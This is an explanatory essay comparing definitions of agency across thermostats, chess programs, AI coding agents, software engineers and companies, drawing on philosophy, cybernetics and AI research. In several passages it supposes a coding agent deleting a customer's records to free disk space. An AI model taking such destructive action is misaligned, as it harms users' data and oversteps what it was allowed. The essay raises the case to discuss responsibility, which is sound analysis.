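# Agency in Humans and AI Systems: Definitions, Scope and Comparison

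## What is agency, and how does it differ from intelligence, autonomy and consciousness?

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals. A person who books a train to visit a friend exercises agency, and so, to a far smaller degree, does a thermostat that switches on a heater when a room cools. Philosophers have long written about agency mostly with people in mind, and engineers have since applied the word to software. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers use "agentic" for programs that pursue tasks with tools and some independence, while philosophers are concerned with intentional action and the mental states that cause it. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than those for human agency.

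An agent is any system that has agency to some degree, which may be a person, an animal, an organisation or a machine. A goal is an outcome toward which a system directs its behaviour, whoever set that goal and whether or not the system is conscious of it. An action is something the system does, as opposed to something that happens to it. One event can be several actions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who intentionally turns on a light and, by doing so, unknowingly alerts a burglar. Similarly, a single software edit often repairs one function and breaks another.

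This wide definition counts a goal "whoever set it", which some philosophers reject. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a Montreal symposium, records Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre's view that an agent pursues its own ends, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. But much of an engineer's work also starts with a goal that somebody else set, and at the same symposium Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and upbringing shape from outside. The definition allows one word to cover very different systems, but it leaves open whether some of them have a richer kind of agency.

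### Five cases

Five systems between them cover most of the range:

| Case | An example of its goal | Who set the goal | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep a room at 20 °C | The occupant | Switch the heating on or off |
| Chess program | Win the game | Its designer | Make any legal move |
| AI coding agent | Make a program pass its tests | The user | Run commands, edit files, search the web |
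| Software engineer | Keep a payment service running | Partly the employer, partly the engineer | Write code, learn new tools, ask for help, refuse, resign |
| Company | Bring a product to market | Owners and managers | Hire, buy, sell, build, sue |

The thermostat serves as a lower limit for agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a similar device, a motion-sensitive light switch, as having only the most basic dimension of agency, which is the ability to start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus.

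The idea that a machine could have a goal owes much to work done in the 1940s. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the machine's output before it overshoots. This became a founding idea of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. By 1993, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals. The current wave of research is much more recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,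 2026) found that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

### What an AI agent is

Most of those papers concern agents built around a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to take in text and produce more text, a small piece at a time. On its own it cannot open a file. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, states that without tools, the model can only respond with text. The tools are ordinary programs that run commands, change files or fetch web pages. Another program, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, connects the model to the tools and runs them together in a loop.

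Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder.
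3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool request.

Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit one of them and run the tests again. The last step is feedback in the 1943 sense, because the result of the edit determines whether the agent does another round.

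Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, so the model's only record of its earlier steps is the text that the harness passes back. When that text grows too long, a shorter version replaces it. The agent is therefore the model, tools and loop together. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 67 such systems, also treats the whole system as the agent and excludes language models by themselves.

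### Having agency and using it

"Agency" can mean either the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for the exercise, so a sleeping engineer would have no agency until she woke. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses it for the capacity, which she keeps while asleep, and calls the manifestation of that capacity "behaviour". The second definition is better for comparisons, because how an engineer compares with a coding agent should not depend on whether she is awake.

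Philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is standing at the line with a racquet and ball and nothing in the way. Similarly, the sleeping engineer has the general ability to repair a program but not the specific one.

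A coding agent that nobody has started is in much the same position, since everything is in place and one command starts it. A bare model, stored on a disk with no harness or tools, is a harder case. The engineer keeps her skill wherever she goes, but the model is a file of numbers that can contribute to a repair only with equipment somebody else supplies. The entry on abilities distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings. Repairing a program is at best a wide ability of the model, but it is much closer to a narrow ability of the assembled agent.

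A single success does not prove a capacity. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it only in a weak sense, because they had no control over the result. Similarly, a program that picks legal chess moves at random will occasionally beat a beginner, but those wins are not evidence of agency directed at winning.

### Where agency comes apart from its neighbours

Intelligence is, roughly, skill at understanding things and solving problems. Agency needs some means of acting as well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and "affordances", their word for the extent of a system's possible actions. A person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact, may be highly intelligent and have no affordances at all. (Many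 patients can still move their eyes and communicate that way, so the example strictly needs the complete form of the condition.)

Bengio and colleagues want to build this separation into machines. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. They concede that the separation would be easy to undo. Someone could repeatedly ask the system what to do to reach a goal, carry out the answer and report what happened. This is the same loop a coding agent runs, with a person or a script as the harness.

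A thermostat, by contrast, has a little agency and practically no intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as a whole as successful agency without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning, according to the Moritz College of Law's announcement of his lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. Whether AI lacks intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means flexible problem-solving, as it does for Chai and Railton, a coding agent that tracks down an unfamiliar fault has some. They also argue that agency and intelligence tend to grow together, because acting is a way of learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, became a champion at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. So the two concepts are distinct, but in practice more of one often brings more of the other.

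Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without another party's involvement. It differs from agency, as Anthropic's coding agent shows, because users can change how autonomous the agent is without changing what it can do. In one mode, the agent stops for approval before every file edit and command. In another, it proceeds without stopping while a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The model, the tools and the range of problems the agent can solve are the same in both modes. A thermostat has high autonomy but little agency, since it can run all winter unattended but has only two actions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also separates the two in its experiments, varying an AI system's autonomy while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant.

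The company is the best example of agency without consciousness. It can outlive all its members, own property that none of them owns and pursue a goal for decades, and Chai and Railton note that it does so without a unified psyche. They see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, though they add that very little is understood about what such experience is or what it contributes. Some philosophers hold that agency requires conscious experience, and on that view neither the company nor the coding agent has agency. The completely paralysed patient, who is wide awake but cannot move, is an example of consciousness without agency. A philosopher might object, however, that such a patient can still perform mental actions, such as deliberately working through a sum.

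The most important distinction is between agency and moral responsibility. Suppose a coding agent, told to free up disk space, deletes a customer's records. The deletion was the agent's action, taken toward a goal, but the blame falls on the people who built it, configured it or gave it access. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) warns that calling such systems agents draws attention away from the organisations behind them, and concludes that AI has no agency in any meaningful sense. The concern is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If agency does not imply responsibility, we can call the program an agent and still hold the company responsible.

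Responsibility also comes in different kinds. Courts fine companies without supposing that a company can feel remorse. For this reason, Fourie (2026) separates legal from moral agency in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, so that lawyers can consider an AI system's legal standing without presuming that it is a moral agent. A person can also be responsible for something she did not do. If the sleeping engineer was on call and had switched off her alarm, the outage is partly her fault, even though she was not acting when it happened.

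### More agency to do what?

Judgments about which of two systems has more agency can depend on the task. Most people would say a software engineer has more agency than a chess program, but that judgment looks wrong when the two play chess.

The trouble is with the question. An ability, in the encyclopedia's account, relates an agent to an action: nobody is simply able, only able to serve, or to speak French. "Has more agency" is unfinished in the same way. A finished claim looks like this:

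> System S has agency toward goal G, in activity A, choosing among actions X, with influence over actors Y.

An activity is a kind of task, such as chess or programming. The actions are closed if someone could list them all in advance, and open if nobody could because the agent can combine, find or create options. Influence over other actors is the ability to change what they do or can do. The claim includes it because one system's agency can shrink or enlarge another's. In *Agency Foundations*, a short encyclopedia entry for AI safety researchers, catubc (2023) asks whether AI systems will deplete or increase human control over the world. The four blanks come from separate lines of research. Putting them in one sentence helps organize the question, but it isn't based on an established theory.

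In chess, the goal is checkmate, and the actions are the legal moves, of which White has twenty at the start. The only other actor is the opponent, whose replies a program can limit, sometimes to one, by giving check. Given this goal, these actions and this opponent, a strong program has far more agency than any living engineer.

If only the actions change, and the engineer can do whatever she can think of between moves, she gains the advantage, although the game is still chess and she is still trying to win. She can run a stronger program on her phone and copy its play, or unplug the computer and win on time.

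If the goal is to restore a payment service that has gone down, a chess program has no agency at all, because no chess move can help fix the service. An engineer can read the logs, undo the latest change, phone the colleague who wrote it, or persuade a manager to close the service for an hour.

The engineer can do many more things than the thermostat, so it is fair to say that her agency is broader, but measuring breadth requires deciding which activities count and how much weight each gets. Chai and Railton give each agent a profile of its positions on several dimensions instead of ranking all agents on a single scale. Even the thermostat exceeds the engineer in some respects. It can keep a room within a degree or so of 20 °C from October to March, which she could not do by working the switch by hand, though she could match it if she were allowed to buy a thermostat.

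## Which definitions of agency can both people and AI systems meet?

Any claim that a system has agency toward some goal assumes that the system can have agency at all, and definitions differ on which systems can. The strictest definitions exclude every machine, and some of them also exclude babies, while the loosest includes earthquakes. Between them are definitions based on what a system does, such as sensing, choosing, acting and correcting its mistakes, and both people and AI systems can meet these. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system could meet a definition that requires beliefs and desires. Current AI systems almost certainly don't meet definitions that require a system to sustain itself.

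### Intentional action

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of action, a being has agency if it can act intentionally. This conception comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, writing in 1957 and 1963. It holds that whatever an agent does is either intentional under some description or follows from something that is, as when someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. It also closely connects acting intentionally with acting for a reason.

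Davidson added a theory of what makes an action intentional. As Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, the agent must have a "primary reason", and that reason must cause the action. It has two parts:

- a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a moral view, toward actions with a certain property
- a belief that this action, under a particular description, has that property

A woman flips a switch intentionally if her desire to light the room and her belief that flipping the switch will light it cause her to flip it. The belief has to be about flipping the switch, because a belief about "turning on the light" would make the same movement intentional only under that description.

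Mental states can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental states caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. The theory therefore has to require that the mental states cause the action in the right way, and Di Nucci argues that decades of attempts to specify "the right way" have failed.

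The standard conception of agency does not have to include Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions. Anscombe and some other philosophers thought the link between a reason and an action was rational and therefore not causal. She and the early Davidson both held that premises can justify an intentional action, with one premise giving the goal and another a way to reach it. A coding agent often writes something of this form before it acts. For example, it may write that the tests must pass, that the date function returns the wrong month, and that it should therefore fix the date function. It is hard to tell whether the agent acts for that reason or only produces the text first.

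Who qualifies as an agent depends on what it takes to have a belief. Davidson thought it took language, which excludes infants and all other animals. A language model produces language, but that doesn't show that it believes anything. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require internal states that really represent the world. Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism instead allows us to attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. According to the encyclopedia's entry, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines on that view.

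### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt (1978) thought that the causes of a movement were the wrong place to look. What matters is whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens. Behaviour is purposive, in his account, when it meets two conditions:

- Adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it.
- Whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments.

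Purposive behaviour is an action when the agent does the guiding, as opposed to some mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent.

The adjustments need not actually happen. Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill who is content with the car's speed and direction and so never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The unnerved climber is not guiding his hand, so on Frankfurt's account he is not acting, which is the right result in the case that troubled Davidson's account. Frankfurt's account also covers infants and animals. He insisted that the difference between acting and merely moving is the same for a spider as for a person, so no definition of action should rely on faculties that spiders lack.

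The thermostat is a harder case for Frankfurt's account. When someone opens a window, it compensates by running the heater for longer, which looks purposive by his conditions. But it is unclear whether the thermostat or a mechanism inside it guides this behaviour. We can tell these apart in a person, because a reflex narrows her pupils in bright light, whereas she raises her hand herself to shade her eyes. A thermostat has nothing besides the mechanism. To apply the account to machines, we would first need to know what the agent is, which is a large part of why we wanted a definition.

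Di Nucci notes that, for a full theory, supporters of the guidance account would have to show that guidance is sufficient for agency as well as necessary. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions of the account problematic and recommends Anscombe's approach instead.

### Self-maintenance

A stricter definition comes from biology and robotics. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that most definitions of "agent" depend on words such as "action" and "goal" that need defining just as badly. They set three conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

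1. **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, without an observer to draw the boundary.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
3. **Normativity.** The system regulates that interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A gas in a container lacks individuality because the container sets its limits. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but it doesn't meet the asymmetry condition because the mother drives the interaction. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but don't serve any of her own norms. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions.

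Asymmetry turns out to be difficult to pin down. It cannot simply mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird supplies very little. Nor can statistics reliably detect it, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for all but a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues use a small piece of mathematics instead. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

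> dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
>
> dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
>
> Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical because agent and environment each change in response to both. The last line breaks the symmetry because the agent changes some of the conditions for a while. The diver's muscles replace the condition of standing on rock with that of free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this definition, since modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

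Their full definition describes an organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network counts as an agent if it also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

All living things meet this definition, but other things can too. The processes could be chemical reactions, but they could also be habits or social practices, so a company might qualify. Its sales pay its staff, the staff make the product, and the product brings in the sales. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a definition of this kind can establish autonomous agency in groups, while one based on intention cannot.

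The thermostat, the chess program and the coding agent all fail Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, because people drew their boundaries and set their standards. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. He argues that AI systems have a boundary in their hardware or software, use computing resources to affect their environment, and "trivially" have norms because people program them to reach goals. But these conditions are weaker than the original ones. Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to come from within the system and explicitly rule out optimising a function that somebody else has fixed. A thermostat would also meet Longin's conditions, and he himself thinks they are too broad, so he proposes degrees of agency between the broad and narrow definitions.

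### Sensing, acting and feedback

Computer scientists have usually used much less demanding definitions. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Infants, thermostats and chess programs all qualify, and so does a company if its employees count as its sensors. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) point out in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that an electric door also qualifies.

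Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a broader definition in 2004, under which any system that initiates a change in its environment is an agent. They accepted that this definition does not distinguish a man from an earthquake. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause".

Functional definitions add some conditions without requiring a mind or a metabolism. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, requires a system to organise five operations around a task:

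1. perceiving its environment
2. keeping track of the state of things
3. reasoning and deciding
4. acting
5. adapting to feedback

The survey excludes single calls to a language model and fixed scripts because they do not revise their behaviour as observations change. A thermostat does, but the requirement to reason and decide excludes it, although someone could argue that comparing 19 degrees with 20 is a very simple decision.

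*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* gives a clearer test. A system needs a way of generating actions, a model of their outcomes, and the ability to adapt when the outcomes change. A thermostat mistakenly wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely because it cannot adapt. A coding agent whose usual test command stops working can read the error message and try another. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, since a model of outcomes may contain only correlations, may add the effects of interventions, or may also include what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

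Another functional definition, from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), requires a system to select, order and revise its behaviour around an aim, which excludes the thermostat. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) discusses a test by Butlin and colleagues, who count systems as agents if they pursue goals by interacting with an environment. They treat learning from feedback as evidence of agency, especially when combined with flexible responses to competing goals. An engineer choosing between a quick repair and a safe one shows this flexibility, but a chess program does not, because its only goal is to win.

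### Recent attempts at a common definition

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, gives the example of two papers presented at the same AI conference. In one, the "agents" were language models that an engineer had linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they were programs that learned to play hide-and-seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements for any AI agent:

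- **Environmental impact:** it makes lasting changes that others can observe or measure.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, whoever set the goal, and can adapt the goal to circumstances.
- **State awareness:** it keeps a record of its environment from one interaction to the next and uses it in decisions.

Simple chatbots and basic classifiers do not meet Bent's three requirements, but a robot vacuum cleaner does. Bent does not apply them entirely consistently. Old-fashioned expert systems are excluded partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the requirements, and the vacuum cleaner does not learn from experience either. Bent also avoids the word "agency", reserving it for a being's capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting. The proposal could make AI research clearer, but it is not meant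 to cover people.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, want a definition that covers both people and AI systems. They hold that anything that can form an intention and carry it out has agency. Because some people deny that machines can have intentions, a footnote broadens "intention" to mean an "impetus for action". This lets AI systems meet the definition, but it removes the difference between an intention and a trigger. A low temperature reading, for example, is an impetus for a thermostat to switch on the heater. The definition can now exclude the thermostat only by requiring that an agent "form" the impetus.

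Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, try the opposite approach. They keep Davidson's requirements and look for their equivalents in a machine. Their minimal definition has three criteria:

- **Intentionality:** the system bases its actions on its own beliefs, desires or plans.
- **Rationality:** its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
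- **Explainability:** an observer can trace its actions to those internal states.

To show that a machine can meet all three, the paper uses active inference, a mathematical theory from neuroscience. An agent of this type has belief-like states, which are probabilities for things it cannot observe directly, and desire-like states, which are built-in preferences for certain observations. It chooses actions by minimising expected free energy, which roughly means favouring actions that are likely to bring about the preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. The demonstration places an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese, an electric shock and a cue. If the agent does not know where the cheese is, it has a reason to check the cue first. Changing the agent's model of the maze produces versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, measured by how much information the agent's actions carry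 about what it will observe next.

The rationality and explainability criteria have problems, though. An active-inference agent always minimises expected free energy, so it passes the rationality test by construction, and any foolish choice can be explained by odd beliefs or preferences. Explainability is a worse criterion because it depends on the observer. A researcher can read a maze-runner's beliefs directly from its equations, but nobody can do that with a large language model or an engineer's brain. The maze-runner therefore passes and the engineer fails if actions must be traceable in practice, but the criterion excludes very little if they need only be traceable in principle.

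Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil base their definition on humans and higher animals but don't require life or consciousness. They define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment, and in turn alter them. In 2024 they concluded that language models were not yet agents, and suggested that a memory system combined with laboratory tools might make them agents. A coding agent that keeps notes from one session to the next is at least closer to meeting the definition. They also think agents must act authentically, and that single-celled organisms don't, because such organisms respond according to their kind and not their individual experience. This rules out bacteria, which another strict definition treats as the model agent.

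### The five cases

Few of these authors discuss all five cases, so most of the entries below come from applying their conditions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent | Software engineer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson: intentional action | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Frankfurt: guidance | Disputed | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Probably |
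| Barandiaran and colleagues: self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Russell and Norvig: sensing and acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion*: five operations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*: adaptation | No | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bent: impact, goals and state | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
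| Feng and colleagues: impetus for action | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wilson and colleagues: Davidson's criteria in a machine | No | Probably | Disputed | Yes, if tracing in principle is enough | Disputed |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil: individual history | No | No | Not yet | Yes | Unclear |
| Capacity to act toward goals | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone agrees that an engineer is an agent. Davidson's language requirement wrongly excludes a six-month-old baby, who is plainly doing something when she reaches for a rattle. Definitions that require an individual mind also have trouble with companies, which sign contracts and launch products that no single employee could. Excluding all machines is less obviously a mistake, because whether machines have agency is the question in dispute. But a definition that excludes them from the start can't be used to compare a coding agent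 with an engineer.

Letting in the thermostat would be the opposite mistake if agency were all or nothing, but not if it comes in degrees.

### Objections to a shared definition

Many critics say that machines have no goals of their own. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model without tools or added memory as driven entirely by its prompt, with no desires or purposes. The paper compares the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes.

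Functionalists reply that a goal's origin matters less than its current role. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) accepts that humans set the goals, and it judges agency by observable behaviour. Human engineers also work toward other people's goals. Even Barandiaran and colleagues allow that some norms come from society, provided the individual adopts them and is affected in some way by success or failure.

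The disagreement is over the last condition, that an agent must have something at stake. If the engineer breaks the payment service, she may lose her job. A coding agent that breaks it is not obviously worse off. Failures during training changed the underlying model, but those changes moved it toward its developer's standard and did nothing to keep it in existence. Functionalists see no reason to require a stake, while proponents of the biological view hold that a system without one is pursuing somebody else's goal.

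A related objection starts from the philosopher Helen Steward's definition of agents as entities that things can be "up to". Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil illustrate this definition with a cat, which can decide whether to scratch the couch but not whether to shed hair. They argue that nothing is up to a Mars rover or to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes.

But Steward's minimum requirement is lower than this suggests. Van Lier explains that an agent need only settle how it does things. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat and which way to go for food. There is a reasonable case that the coding agent meets this standard. The user decides that the tests must pass, and the agent settles which file to open and whether to rewrite a function or undo a change.

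A critic could answer that fixed numbers and a random draw settle these things, not the agent. Randomness alone isn't control, since a person who rolls a six doesn't control the result. But the same worry applies to people. Steward holds that agency is incompatible with a fully deterministic world, so on her view, if our world is deterministic, nothing is up to the engineer either. Functionalists avoid this problem by asking only whether the system's own processing makes the difference between one action and another. To Steward, that test leaves out what makes agency worth defining, which is that actions are up to the agent.

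Longin explains that on the narrow, Davidsonian view, mental states must arise from the system itself, so representations that a developer put there do not count. Wilson and colleagues respond most directly, by proposing to build states that play the same role as beliefs and desires. A coding agent arguably has something similar. Its record that a particular test fails changes when the test passes, and this leads it to make different edits. Functionalists question whether a belief needs to do anything more than this.

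Realists answer that an internal state can play the same role as a belief without representing the world. They may be right, but philosophers have no generally accepted account of mental representation, so it is hard to show that the engineer has it and the coding agent lacks it. Behavioural tests for goals will not satisfy realists, who want to know what the internal states are about. Requiring explicit beliefs and desires also causes problems in explaining human action. A jazz musician improvises without working through premises, and some philosophers conclude that much skilled human action needs no mental representations. Defenders of the standard theory reply that they never required conscious deliberation, and that the musician's longer-term plans still involve representations.

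The remaining requirement is self-maintenance, but a functionalist can object that it seems to have little to do with acting well. If a coding agent had to pay for its own servers out of its earnings and shut down when the money ran out, it would have a reason of sorts to keep going, but it would repair software exactly as well as before. A hunger striker also acts deliberately against the needs of her own body. Barandiaran and colleagues can count her as an agent because they allow an agent to maintain its habits or psychological stability instead of its metabolism. However, the more kinds of maintenance they allow, the harder it is to explain why no machine could qualify.

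They could reply that they are asking what makes an action belong to a system, not how skilled the system is. On their view, the paying agent would need a network of processes that depend on each other, not just a bank balance. This reply is fair, and it suggests that the two sides are partly defining different things.

### What the chosen definition gains and loses

"The capacity to act toward goals" is a functional definition, and its main advantage is that it allows humans and AI systems to be compared. It covers the baby, the company and the coding agent without requiring anyone to reject the stricter accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers can read the standard theory as describing one important kind of agency, intentional agency, and accept more basic kinds alongside it. Self-maintaining agency can be another kind. The question is then which kinds of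 agency a coding agent has, and how much of each.

This definition depends heavily on what "act" and "goal" mean, which is the fault that Barandiaran and colleagues found in earlier definitions. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that agency requires guidance toward a goal to come mainly from inside the system. They regard a rock falling down a well as very slightly goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom, but think it has little or no agency because it controls no part of itself. For the same reason, a swimmer is not acting when a rip current drags her out to sea, but is acting when she swims out to escape noisy children. The meaning of "act" has to include some condition like this, or the rock would count as an agent. The thermostat just about meets the condition, because its sensor, setting and switch are all inside it.

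The definition also draws no sharp line between the thermostat and the engineer, so the word "agency" conveys less than people expect. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that we rely on machines but trust agents, and that we expect agents like ourselves to understand why something is wrong. Someone who hears that a coding agent has agency might therefore assume it understands that it would be wrong to delete a customer's records. On this definition, agency means only that it can act toward goals, and it might delete the records to free up disk space.

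## How can one tell whether a system is acting toward a goal?

Any behaviour fits some goal, so goals are easy to attribute. A rock in a field does exactly what it would do if it wanted to lie still. Even a complicated system pursues its goal perfectly if the goal is defined as doing whatever the system did. By this reasoning, a coding agent that wrecked five of the ten files it should have repaired had the goal of wrecking those five and achieved it perfectly.

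The claim that a system has goal G is informative only if some evidence could contradict it.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave an early answer in *Intentional Systems* (1971) for systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He called this method the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. Between them is the design stance, which assumes a thing works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

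On this account, attributing a goal to a system has to improve predictions of what it will do. Saying that the rock "wants to lie still" adds nothing, because physics already predicts that it will stay where it is. Nobody could work out a strong chess program's next move by following the currents in its circuits, but anyone who plays chess and assumes the program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

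In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that goals are more than a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every physical event on Earth. A woman answers the telephone, and an Earthling who overhears her predicts that her husband will arrive within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. A Martian can predict this too, by calculating the path of every particle, but without the intentional stance it would find the Earthling's success miraculous. The Earthling relies on a pattern that would have held even if the husband had taken another road or bought the wine at another shop. Dennett concludes that such patterns in behaviour are real and that a purely physical description misses them.

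A commenter on *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, an Alignment Forum post about Dennett, takes the idea further and thinks its real point is that nothing, including us, simply is or isn't an agent. This claim is stronger than the Martian story requires, because the husband's arrival is a fact about the world, and so is the success of the method that predicted it.

A more practical problem is that "improves prediction" is vague. A thermostat's goal predicts its behaviour well, but so does the rule "if the room is below 20 °C, switch on". Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that attributing a goal adds something only when the goal unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. This test would exclude the thermostat but include an engineer who restores a payment service by reading logs one day and telephoning a colleague the next, since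 those two activities share little except their purpose.

Computer scientists have tried to replace such judgments with explicit tests. Three of the best-developed tests are changing the system's circumstances, comparing rival explanations of its behavior, and scoring how well a goal predicts its choices.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given what the system can observe. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

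In an introductory blog post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to keep his lawn green. To find out whether a green lawn is his goal, one could replace the grass with a variety that needs less water. If he then waters less, the effect on the lawn was part of his reason for watering. If he waters as much as before, perhaps the sprinkler is on a timer, or he likes the sound.

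The test works only if Mr Jones can find out about the change. If someone swaps the grass overnight and checks the sprinkler the next morning, Mr Jones will fail because he doesn't know about the swap. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes a system can take into account when it chooses a policy from changes that come too late.

Their own example has numbers. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

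> 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after cheese should switch to left. They could also leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. It should switch in that case too, choosing left in order to end up on the right.

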